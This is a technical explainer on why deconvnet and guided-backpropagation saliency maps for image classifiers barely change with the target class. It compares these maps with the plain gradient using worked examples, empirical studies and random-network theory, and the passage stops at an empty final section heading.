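# Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the class being explained

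## Three ways to send a class score back to the pixels

Deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient are three methods for visualising what led to an image classifier's output. Each starts from one number at the top of the network, usually the score for a class such as "tabby cat", and works back through the layers to the image. This produces a value for every colour channel of every pixel. People display these values as a map and commonly read its bright areas as the parts of the photograph that counted towards the class.

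The three procedures use the same weights and the same starting point, and they treat nearly every kind of layer identically. They differ only at the ReLU, where the network sets negative numbers to zero. Because of this difference, the plain gradient tends to give a speckled, noisy map, while the other two give crisp outlines that barely change with the chosen class.

### The classifier

All three methods apply to convolutional networks, which process an image in a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one, which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In its first layer, a convolution slides 96 learned filters, each 7 pixels square, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter. Each number then goes through a ReLU (rectified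 linear unit), which outputs max(y, 0) for an input y and is called active when y is positive. Max-pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

Later layers repeat these operations on the feature maps below them. The network ends with a few dense layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The last dense layer has one output per class. The standard version of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes.

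These last outputs are the logits, raw scores that can take either sign. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The backward methods normally start from the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), while describing a related technique that generates an image to maximise a class's score. They noted that one can raise a class's probability simply by lowering the scores of other classes. The number the backward pass starts from is called the target. It need not be a logit, and in the early work it was often the activation of a unit in the middle of the network.

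### The backward pass

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the plain gradient with a linear classifier, whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixels in image I plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. The weight on a pixel is the rate at which the score changes with that pixel, so pixels with large weights matter most. A deep network is not linear overall, but close to any one image it is approximately linear, with w equal to the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels at that image. That derivative is the plain gradient. If its value at some pixel is −2, brightening that pixel very slightly lowers the score by about twice the amount of the brightening.

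The gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels can be computed in a single run of backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network. In training, backpropagation finds how the error depends on the weights, which are then adjusted. Here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. The chain rule lets it proceed one layer at a time. Each layer receives a backward signal from above, a set of numbers recording how much the class score would change with each of that layer's outputs. The layer then converts this signal about its outputs into a signal about its inputs.

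Sending the signal back through a convolutional or dense layer is easy, because the layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant. If an input feeds an output with weight 0.2, the backward signal at that output is multiplied by 0.2 on its way back to that input. For the whole layer, this means multiplying by the transpose of the matrix, which for a convolution is the same as convolving with the flipped filter. This step is the same for every image and doesn't use the added constants.

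The backward pass through max-pooling needs information from the image. If a window holds the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, its output is 5. A small change to the 5 changes the output by the same amount, while a small change to any other value has no effect. The derivative therefore sends the whole backward value to the position of the 5 and zero to the others. This requires a record from the forward pass of which position held the largest value in each window, and these records are called pooling switches.

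Zeiler and Fergus arrived at both operations by trying to reconstruct each layer's input from its output, rather than by differentiating. They used flipped filters to try to undo the filtering. A maximum can't be truly inverted, so they stored the switches and put each reconstructed value back where the maximum had been. Simonyan and colleagues later compared this reconstruction with differentiation, layer type by layer type, and showed that the two coincide for convolution and pooling. Guided backpropagation, which came later, uses both steps unchanged.

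(There is a minor exception. AlexNet, an influential early ImageNet classifier, also has layers that normalise responses across filters. Deconvnet skips these on the way back, whereas the original gradient method differentiates them. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tried both treatments and found that the choice made little difference.)

### What happens at a ReLU

For one ReLU unit, let y be its input in the forward pass and R the backward signal arriving at its output. Write 1[y>0] for a quantity that is 1 if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The methods pass the following down to the layer below:

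- plain gradient: R · 1[y>0]
- deconvnet: max(R, 0)
- guided backpropagation: max(R, 0) · 1[y>0]

The plain gradient follows ordinary calculus. It passes the backward signal unchanged through active units and sets it to zero at inactive ones, because a small change to an inactive unit's input leaves its output at zero. The record of which units were active for this image is called the forward mask. Deconvnet sets negative values in the backward signal to zero, a step called the backward ReLU, and doesn't use the forward mask. Guided backpropagation applies both the mask and the backward ReLU, so a value survives only if it is positive and the unit was active.

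Four units are enough to show every combination of signs.

| Unit | y | R | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the methods give matching results for units 1 and 4. Unit 2 is active and counts against the class, but both modified rules remove its value from the backward pass. Unit 3 is inactive for this image, but deconvnet still passes its value back because the unit would have supported the class if it had been active.

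It helps to carry the example down to the pixels. Let the image have just two pixels, with values 2 and 1, and let the four units weight them by (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). That gives the y column above. Let the class score be the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by its R, so the score is 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. Multiplying what each rule passes down by the units' weights, and adding up, gives these maps:

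- plain gradient: (3, −2)
- deconvnet: (1, 2)
- guided backpropagation: (3, 0)

If the second pixel rises from 1 to 1.1, units 3 and 4 stay inactive and the score falls from 4 to 3.8. This is a rate of −2, which matches the plain gradient. The guided map has a zero at that pixel, and the deconvnet map has the wrong sign, so neither is the derivative of the class score, even in a network this small. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, acknowledged this, calling what the two methods compute an "imputed" version of the gradient.

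In a deep network, both modified rules delete negative signals at every ReLU layer, which removes some evidence for the class as well as evidence against it. For example, a unit may suppress a higher unit that counts against "cat". The lower unit then helps "cat" along that path, and the plain gradient there is positive because it is the product of two negative values. Both modified rules block this contribution because the backward signal at the higher unit is negative, and they replace it with zero before it reaches the lower unit.

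The backward ReLU also removes a useful property, linearity. Once the forward pass has fixed the masks and switches, the plain gradient is linear in its target, so the map for "cat score minus dog score" is the cat map minus the dog map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that rectifying the backward signal makes the backward pass non-linear. In the toy network, reversing the sign of the target changes the backward signals to −3, 2, −2 and 1. The plain gradient flips to (−3, 2), but the guided map goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2) instead of (−3, 0).

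In a network without ReLUs, the three methods would produce the same map. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) use this fact in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* to argue against the common practice of explaining all such maps by analogy with a linear classifier. The analogy cannot account for why the maps differ in sharpness or in dependence on the class.

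The names of these methods vary between papers. Nie and colleagues call the plain gradient the "saliency map", a phrase other authors use for any map of this kind. Mahendran and Vedaldi call the plain gradient SaliNet. Their DeSaliNet method is a reinvention of guided backpropagation, as Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

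### Turning the values into a picture

The backward pass produces three signed numbers at each pixel of a colour image, with no fixed scale, and papers differ in how they convert these to a displayed map. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. Sixt and colleagues describe summing the absolute values as the usual practice for the gradient. Arras and colleagues found no consensus, so they tried ten ways of merging the channels and reported the best-performing one for each method. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied an S-shaped function to their values to make the printed images clearer.

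Researchers then generally normalise each map separately, for instance by rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1, as Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) describe in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. This is harmless when looking at one map, but it discards the map's overall strength, so maps of (3, 0) and (300, 0) look the same.

Rescaling a map for display removes some differences between the methods. Zeiler and Fergus began the backward pass with the chosen unit's actual activation, whereas a derivative begins with 1. For a positive activation, this only multiplies the whole map by a constant under any of the three rules, and rescaling removes that constant. Rescaling can also hide the influence of the class. If switching from "cat" to "dog" only halves every value in the map, the two displayed maps are identical, and a viewer can't tell that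 the class had any effect. Taking absolute values loses information too, because a pixel that raised the score then looks the same as one that lowered it.

### From neurons to decisions

None of the three rules began as a general tool for justifying a classifier's decisions, though the plain gradient came close.

Deconvnets were originally a technique for learning features without labels. Zeiler and Fergus used them on trained networks to see what activates a given intermediate feature map. They took the feature map's nine strongest activations across a set of validation images and projected each one back to the pixels. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to image patches that seemed to have little in common, but their projections highlighted the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to improve AlexNet's design. Projections from its second layer showed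 artefacts, which they traced to the large stride of the first-layer filters. They reduced the stride and the filter size, and accuracy improved.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" uses a ReLU in the backward pass because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of one should not be negative either. That makes good sense for reconstructing a layer's contents, but it has nothing to do with evidence for a class, and it is much less obvious why the same rule should be right for measuring what influenced a score. The paper also observes that, because the switches are specific to one image, a projection resembles a small piece of that image, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation.

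To find out what the classifier relied on, Zeiler and Fergus used a different experiment, in which they covered parts of the image with a grey square and measured how the class probability changed. They found that a neuron's activation and the predicted class can depend on different parts of an image. In one photograph, the strongest feature map in the top layer responded to people's faces, while the classifier's output depended on the dog.

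Simonyan and colleagues wanted their map to locate an object of a given class, using a network trained only on image labels, without outlines or boxes. They took the strongest 5% of the map's pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the weakest 30% as background, then used a standard segmentation program to find the boundary. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this method had an error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which had been trained for the task, had an error of 29.9%, but their own fully supervised entry from the previous year had an error of 50.0%.

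Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, and therefore without switches. Deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure for the network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked, apparently because the forward mask supplied the information about the image that the switches would otherwise have carried. To compare the methods on equal terms, they added max-pooling to the trained network, which gave deconvnet its switches, but guided backpropagation still gave the sharper picture. They suspected that adding pooling after training had put deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start and got the same result. They judged image quality by eye throughout. They argued for the backward ReLU because it blocks the influence of neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study. This is useful for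 seeing what excites a neuron, but an account of why a classifier chose one class over another should also include the neurons that lowered a class's score.

By 2016, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues were already presenting guided backpropagation, in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, as the sharpest view of the features important for a classification. They applied it to four networks with error rates from 41.8% down to 23.4%, and took the crisper maps of the more accurate networks as a sign that those networks focused better on the relevant features. That inference holds only if the maps show what the network based its decision on. If the sharpness comes mostly from the image passing through the filters, as later work on guided backpropagation argues, it reveals little about how the network chose its answer.

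### Insensitive to the class, or to the model

Two complaints about these maps often appear together, and they are easy to run into one.

Class insensitivity means that the map stays nearly the same, up to scale, when the target class changes while the image and network stay fixed. One can test for this by comparing the maps for "cat" and "dog".

An explanation method is insensitive to the model if its map stays nearly the same when the network's weights change but the image doesn't. The standard test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, who replaced trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and compared the maps before and after. They give the example of the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the explanation. Guided backpropagation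 became the stock example of a method that fails this test, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still uses it as one.

A map can have either fault without the other. Nie and colleagues found a case where the map was insensitive to the class but not fully insensitive to the model. They took VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer classifier, gave it trained weights up to some layer and left the later layers random. The guided map kept changing as more of the convolutional layers received their trained weights, then barely changed when the dense layers received theirs. So the map depended on what the convolutional layers had learned, even though it was almost the same for every class.

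Conversely, a method's maps can vary with the class and still explain nothing about the model. Suppose a program highlights green pixels for "lawn" and blue pixels for "sky" without using the network. Its maps would pass a test of class sensitivity, but they would stay the same however the network's weights were randomised.

Changing the target class and randomising the last layer are similar tests, which is probably why people confuse them. A logit is a weighted sum of the units just below it, and each class has its own set of weights. Switching the target from "cat" to "dog" replaces one set with another, and randomising the last layer replaces it with a random set. A map that is unaffected by one change will usually be unaffected by the other. The tests differ more further down the network, because randomising an early convolutional layer alters the filters that every class's signal passes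 through.

Model insensitivity may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes purpose-built tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well in a modified version of the weight test. A failed test on ImageNet photographs therefore depends on the combination of method, network and kind of image, and it does not by itself show how the map responds to a change of class.

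## What happens to the map when the target class is changed

The simplest test of class insensitivity compares the maps for two target classes on the same image and network. The forward masks and pooling switches are the same for both targets, and only the values that enter at the top of the backward pass differ. Several groups have run versions of this test and agree that guided backpropagation and deconvnet give almost the same map for any class. They disagree about the plain gradient, and much of that disagreement is about how to compare two noisy images.

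### Swapping one target for another

Mahendran and Vedaldi fed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the resulting masks and switches. They then ran the backward pass from the most active neuron in a layer, from a random neuron that gave a non-blank map, and from all the neurons at once, each with a random positive weight. They did this for the last layer, where the neurons are the class logits, and for the last pooling layer. Under each of the three backward rules, the maps from these three choices barely differed, particularly when the backward pass began at the logits.

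The random mixture is the most telling of these starting points because it combines 1,000 classes and corresponds to none of them, yet the result was still a picture of the house. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the masks and switches largely determine the picture, so the maps are poor descriptions of individual neurons. This also weakens the evidence from Zeiler and Fergus's projections of a feature map's strongest activations. The images that produce those activations are already typical of what activates the feature map, so some of what a projection seems to reveal about a neuron comes from the choice of image.

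Nie and colleagues also began by comparing maps by eye, using a photograph of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16. They computed maps for the highest logit and for several others picked at random. The deconvnet and guided maps were almost the same for every logit, while the plain gradient's map changed a great deal. They saw the same pattern with photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff, and with ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. The ResNet-50 maps also had a grid-like texture, which they tentatively attributed to the skip connections.

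They then measured how much the map changes with the target class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they chose two logits at random, computed the map for each, and took the L2 distance between the maps (the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding values). The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for either modified rule. Deconvnet's was slightly larger than guided backpropagation's.

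Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random logit, using 200 ImageNet images. They measured similarity with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. Across a wide range of methods, one group, including deconvnet and guided backpropagation, scored very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The same two groups appeared on ResNet-50.

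Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, compared the map for the class the network scored highest with the map for the class it scored lowest. They used two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC, and two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one map is a brighter or dimmer copy of the other, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when they are opposites. The correlation averaged 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.461 for the plain gradient. In one photograph, the guided backpropagation maps for the top class, "cat", and the bottom class, "bed", were almost identical.

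Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, ran a similar comparison on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They used Spearman correlation, which compares only how two maps rank the pixels. The correlation for guided backpropagation was again close to 1, at every layer where they computed a map. So the result for guided backpropagation holds across several networks, image collections and measures of similarity.

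How to interpret these scores depends on which classes were compared. Rebuffi and colleagues expected the map for the least likely class to be uninformative, since that class is not in the picture. A method clearly fails this test if it draws the same crisp outline for "black widow spider" as for "corgi" in a photograph of a corgi, but the test is easy to pass because the two classes are so different. Li and colleagues reported a correlation of just 0.013 for Grad-CAM, an activation-based method that builds a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer. Yet *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes. These findings may differ because plausible classes are harder to separate than the most and least likely ones.

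Photographs of two recognisable objects are a fairer test, because the map for each class then has its own object to highlight. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image, used such photographs. It rescaled the maps for the two classes to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. Guided backpropagation appeared to separate the two objects least well of the methods compared.

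Sixt and colleagues think the single-object photographs in ImageNet helped hide the problem. If a picture contains only a cat, a clean outline of the cat looks like a good explanation of "cat", and nobody has much reason to ask for the "dog" map. When an explanation did look odd, it was easy to blame the network, because no one knew what the right explanation was.

### Turning a panda into a busby

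Nie and colleagues also changed the class with an adversarial example, an image altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the error. They started from a photograph of a panda that VGG-16 classified correctly. VGG-16 classified the altered image as a busby, a tall fur hat.

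Nie and colleagues compared each method's map for the original photograph with its map for the altered one, starting from the class the network preferred for each photograph. The plain gradient's map changed significantly, while the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. They took this as further confirmation that the plain gradient is class-sensitive and that the other two methods recover the image.

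This test changes more than the target class. The pixels differ slightly and, as Nie and colleagues point out, so do the states of ReLU units in the middle of the network, which means the forward masks change too. This strengthens the result for the modified rules, since their maps hardly changed even though the target and some of the masks did.

Altering the photograph makes the plain gradient's result harder to interpret. The map could change because of the new target or because of the new masks, since new masks would alter the gradient even if the target were still "panda". Separating the two effects requires two more maps, one for "busby" on the original photograph and one for "panda" on the altered photograph. If the "panda" map changes just as much between the two photographs, the change of class contributed little to the difference.

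The test also can't show why the modified maps stay the same. A method that copies the image and a method that outlines whatever object stands out in the photograph would both give nearly the same map each time, because the pixels have hardly changed.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, ran a similar comparison on VGG-16 with three kinds of attack. The maps for a clean image and its adversarial versions looked the same for every method except the one they were proposing. They described this as a general failing of existing saliency methods, which is hard to reconcile with the large change Nie and colleagues saw in the plain gradient. Both groups judged sample pictures by eye. A plain-gradient map is mostly speckle, and whether two such maps look the same depends on whether one compares the individual specks or the area they cover.

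### Whether the plain gradient depends on the class

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain gradient, like the two modified rules, depends only weakly on the chosen neuron, whereas Nie and colleagues found that it depends strongly on the class. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among those who had already observed the plain gradient's sensitivity, although their paper reports the opposite. Rebuffi and colleagues correctly cite the same paper as evidence that all three methods are insensitive.

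The two experiments used different networks and methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared one strongly active neuron in AlexNet with a random neuron and a random mixture, and judged the pictures by eye. Nie and colleagues compared arbitrary pairs of logits in VGG-16, both by eye and with a distance computed value by value over 10,000 images.

This last difference could account for most of the conflict, because the two groups may have been measuring different things. Two maps can highlight the same region of a photograph while having completely different patterns of positive and negative values inside it. Take a strip of six pixels with an object covering the first four, and suppose the plain gradient gives these maps for two classes:

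- class A: (4, −3, 3, −4, 0, 0)
- class B: (−3, −4, 4, 3, 0, 0)

Both maps pick out the object and ignore the background, so someone looking for the highlighted region would call them the same. Value by value they are unrelated. Taking absolute values, as many papers do for display, turns them into (4, 3, 3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 4, 3, 0, 0), and the numbers change accordingly:

| Measure | Signed values | Absolute values |
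|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0.88 |
| L2 distance, each map scaled to length 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

So the same two gradients can support either side of the dispute. Mahendran and Vedaldi's description of their results fits the idea of a shared region. They wrote that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both emphasise whatever foreground object the network detected in the forward pass, whichever neuron the backward pass starts from. Information about the object's location comes mainly from the masks and switches, which are the same for every class.

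The result for a random mixture of neurons also fits this explanation. The plain gradient is linear in its target, so the map for a mixture of neurons is the same mixture of their separate maps. Mixing many speckled patterns on the house produces another speckled pattern on the house, which looks much like the map for any one neuron.

The scores from the other studies are also consistent with classes sharing a region but not a pattern. Li and colleagues' average correlation of 0.461 for the plain gradient is well below guided backpropagation's 0.99 but also well above zero. This explanation is probably the best reading of the evidence, but it isn't proven, because the two experiments used different networks and different measures, and AlexNet's gradients may vary less between classes than VGG-16's do.

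People use these maps to see which regions of a photograph counted towards a class. If a plain-gradient map covers the same dog for "dog" and for "sofa", the different arrangement of its specks doesn't help them much.

### Positive and negative values

Taking absolute values can make unrelated maps look similar and opposite maps identical. When Rebuffi and colleagues added up the gradient's colour channels with their signs intact, they found that the maps for the most likely and least likely classes were negatively correlated. They attributed this to the network having learned opposite relationships for the two classes, so that changes which favour one tend to count against the other.

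In the two-pixel network from the previous section, reversing the target changed the plain gradient from (3, −2) to (−3, 2). These two maps are exact opposites, so the gradient depends strongly on the target. But if the maps show only absolute values, both become (3, 2), and the method appears to ignore the target.

Taking absolute values also brings unrelated noise maps closer together. If two maps each have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the L2 distance between them is √(2 − 2c). Identical maps are 0 apart, unrelated signed maps are about 1.41 apart and opposite maps are 2 apart. With no negative values, c can't fall below zero, and even unrelated maps have some overlap. For two maps of independent Gaussian noise with many pixels, taking absolute values raises c from about 0 to about 0.64. The distance drops by about 40%, from 1.41 to 0.85, without any change to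 the network or the classes.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the usual step of summing absolute values across the colour channels tends by itself to raise similarity. A plain gradient that scores 0.6 in one study and −0.2 in another may well have behaved the same way in both.

### Why a large distance is weak evidence

High similarity between the maps for two very different classes is good evidence that a method is class-insensitive, but low similarity is much weaker evidence that the maps contain anything useful about the class. Li and colleagues say that a low correlation on their own test is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

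Nie and colleagues' own experiment contains the clearest counterexample. They repeated the distance measurement on a VGG-16 with random weights, and the plain gradient again had a much larger average distance than the two modified rules. An untrained network hasn't learned any classes, so its "tabby" logit is an arbitrary combination of arbitrary features. The plain gradient's map for that logit is noise, as they also prove for a simplified random network. The large distance only means that two patterns of noise differ, so a program that ignored the photograph and drew new random dots for each class would do just as well on this test.

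In the trained network, some of the difference between the maps for different classes presumably comes from what the network has learned, but the average distance doesn't measure how much. Picking the logits at random makes the distance even harder to interpret. With 1,000 classes, two random logits will usually both be for things that aren't in the photograph, and it isn't obvious what a correct map for either would look like. If the maps for "trombone" and "lakeside" differ greatly on a picture of a cat, that doesn't mean the method has found the evidence for either class.

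SSIM has the same weakness. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated random maps attain very low SSIM scores. This explains why noisy gradient maps did so well on the weight-randomisation test, where a low SSIM counts as a pass. The proof concerns any two maps, so it also applies to maps for two different logits. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment, a score near 1 is still informative, but a score of 0.4 could mean that a method responds to the class, that its maps are noisy, or both. SSIM therefore can't reliably rank the methods in the lower group.

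A large distance between maps can also be uninformative for reasons other than noise. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports that Deep Taylor Decomposition, which sends only positive relevance back through the network, produced maps for two classes that were further apart in L2 distance, on average, than those of guided backpropagation or deconvnet. But when the two logits had the same sign, the maps were practically identical. When only one logit was negative, its map was zero everywhere and the other was not, which made the distance large. A user could learn from this whether a logit was positive, which the network's output already shows, but not where in the photograph the evidence was.

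### The strength of the map

One objection is that the usual tests understate how much guided maps vary between classes, because nearly all of them rescale each map separately before comparing or use a correlation that ignores scale. To examine what this removes, Gu and Tresp took a VGG-16 fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC and selected photographs containing objects from several classes. They computed a guided map for each class present and compared the maps in pairs.

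They first recorded which pixels in each map were zero. For every pair of maps, the two records agreed at almost all pixels. They then averaged each map's original, unrescaled values and divided the difference between the two averages by the larger one. The result ranged from 0 to 0.8, where 0.8 means that one map's average is five times the other's.

The two-pixel network can reproduce this. Its guided map for the original class was (3, 0). Suppose a second class sends backward signals of 1, −5, 4 and 2 to the four units. Only the first unit is active and receives a positive signal, so the guided map is (1, 0). The two maps have averages of 1.5 and 0.5, a relative difference of 0.67 on Gu and Tresp's measure, but after rescaling both are (1, 0). The plain gradient changes from (3, −2) to (1, −5), and rescaling can't make those two match.

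Gu and Tresp concluded that guided maps contain information about the class and that rescaling hides it. They are right that the raw maps differ, but a difference in average strength comes from a single number for each class's whole map. It might show that the "dog" map is stronger than the "sofa" map, but it can't show that the network found its evidence for "dog" on the left of the picture and for "sofa" on the right. For that, the relative values within the map would have to change with the class, and the correlation of 0.99 that Li and colleagues measured suggests they can change only slightly.

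The choice of divisor can also distort a comparison between rescaled maps. Gu and Tresp note that the largest value in a map is noisy and often an outlier. Suppose one pixel is 100 in the maps for both classes and every other pixel is between 0 and 5. Dividing by the maximum leaves a single bright dot on an almost black picture and shrinks the L2 distance between the maps, however much the other pixels differ. Gu and Tresp therefore divided each colour channel by the sum of its values instead.

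## Theory for random networks: why guided backpropagation returns the image

Comparing maps for different classes shows that guided backpropagation largely ignores the class, but not what the maps contain instead. Nie and colleagues studied this question in untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers. Such weights contain no information about cats or even edges, so anything recognisable in a map must come from the photograph. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a simple untrained network with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever logit it starts from. The plain gradient returns noise, and so does deconvnet unless the network has max-pooling.

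### A single layer of random filters

The theorem is about a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a dense layer that outputs the logits. At each position, a filter takes in a small patch of the image. For a 7 by 7 filter on a colour image, the patch has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. We write these as a vector x, and the filter's weights as a vector w of the same length. The input to the ReLU is the dot product w·x, so the filter is active at this patch when w·x is positive. To compute a logit, the dense layer multiplies each ReLU output by a weight v and adds up the results. Every combination of filter, position and class has its own v.

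Nie and colleagues draw every entry of w and every v independently from a zero-mean Gaussian. The formulas below use a standard deviation of 1, because any other value only rescales the map.

The backward pass starts with 1 at the chosen logit, so the backward signal at each ReLU is simply v. The ReLU rule decides which signals get through. The convolution then multiplies each surviving signal by its filter w and adds the result to the map at the patch's position. Each patch therefore contributes a weighted sum of filters:

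- plain gradient: the sum of v·w over the active filters
- deconvnet: the sum of max(v, 0)·w over all the filters
- guided backpropagation: the sum of max(v, 0)·w over the active filters

The map is the sum of these contributions over all positions. The class affects this sum only through the v's, and the photograph affects it only through which filters are active. In deconvnet, the photograph doesn't affect the sum at all.

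### Why the filters add up to the patch

Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, so their average is zero. The forward mask removes about half of them and keeps the active ones, which point less than 90 degrees away from the patch.

To find the average of what remains, split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The mask depends only on the part along the patch. The part at right angles is still equally likely to point either way in any direction, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is positive for every active filter, so it builds up. If z is a standard Gaussian number, the average of max(z, 0) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Counting the removed filters as zeros, and writing x̂ for the patch rescaled to length 1, the average is

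E[w · 1[w·x>0]] = x̂/√(2π).

Guided backpropagation replaces each class weight v with max(v, 0), whose average is also 1/√(2π). Since v and w are independent, the two averages multiply to give x̂/(2π). With N filters, the patch contributes about N/(2π) times x̂, plus random noise that becomes relatively smaller as N grows. Adding each patch's copy at its own position rebuilds the image, which is the result of Theorem 1.

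The result is the same for every class because switching the target from "cat" to "dog" only replaces one set of random class weights v with another, and after the backward ReLU both sets have the same positive average. Both ReLU steps are necessary. The forward mask keeps only filters that point towards the patch, and the backward ReLU prevents the class weights from cancelling them out.

### Eight filters in two dimensions

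Zheng and colleagues illustrate the argument with a drawing of eight hidden units and a two-dimensional input. A numerical example of the same kind has eight filters of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart, and an input that points at 10 degrees. The active filters are those at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Suppose their weights, in that order, are (1, −2, 1, 1) for class A and (1, 1, −1, −1) for class B.

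For class A, the plain gradient adds the filters at −45, 45 and 90 degrees and subtracts twice the filter at 0 degrees. This gives the vector (−0.59, 1), which points at about 120 degrees. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weight and gets (1.41, 1), which points at about 35 degrees. The same steps for class B give the second column:

| Direction of the map | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
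| Plain gradient | 120° | −67.5° |
| Guided backpropagation | 35° | −22.5° |

The plain gradients for the two classes point in almost opposite directions. Class A's gradient is about 110 degrees from the input and class B's is about 78 degrees from it, while both guided maps are within 33 degrees of the input.

In a network with one hidden layer, a guided backpropagation map never has a negative dot product with the input. The map is a sum of active filters with non-negative weights, and every active filter has a positive dot product with the input. This holds for any class weights and any filters, including trained ones. Random weights spread the active filters evenly around the input, so with many filters the sum points almost exactly in the input's direction. With only eight filters, an equal sum of the four active ones points at 22.5 degrees, while the input is at 10.

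### How many filters it takes

Nie and colleagues use a general bound on averages of random vectors to estimate how many filters are needed. For filters with p weights and an error of ε, the number of filters N must be of the order of p/ε². A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. They conclude that small filters make the image easy to recover.

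The bound doesn't say how similar the maps for two classes will be, but this follows from the same assumptions. Consider one patch. The copy of the patch in the guided map has length N/(2π). For the noise, the average of max(v, 0)² is 1/2, and the average squared length of a filter after masking is p/2. Each filter therefore contributes p/4 to the squared length of the noise, apart from a negligible correction. The contributions are independent, so the noise from N filters has a length of about √(Np)/2. Dividing the length of the copy by the length of the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

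r = √(N/p)/π.

Now compare two classes. Their maps use the same active filters with separate sets of v's. On average, the dot product of the two maps is N²/(4π²) + Np/(4π), and the squared length of each map is N²/(4π²) + Np/4. The first term in each expression comes from the copy of the patch and the second from the noise. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the two guided maps:

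cosine = (r² + 1/π)/(r² + 1).

For the plain gradient, the v's average to zero, so the dot product does too, and the expected cosine is 0 for any number of filters. For p = 27, the formulas give:

| Number of filters | r | Cosine, guided | Cosine, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 2,700 | 3.18 | 0.94 | 0 |

The cosine between two classes' guided maps stays above 1/π, or about 0.32, even when the copy of the patch is far too faint to see. Both maps are sums of the same active filters with non-negative weights, so they share some of the noise as well as the copy. The maps can therefore be similar even when neither looks like the photograph.

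These figures are for a single patch. A full map is closer to the image because patches overlap. If a 3 by 3 filter visits every position, each pixel lies in nine patches. The nine copies of the pixel reinforce each other, while most of the noise is independent, so r² becomes about nine times larger. With 64 filters, as in VGG-16's first layer, r rises to about 1.5 and the cosine to 0.78. This is well below the average correlation of 0.99 that Li and colleagues measured on trained networks. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that a single random layer doesn't explain all of the class insensitivity seen in practice.

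### Why the plain gradient is noise

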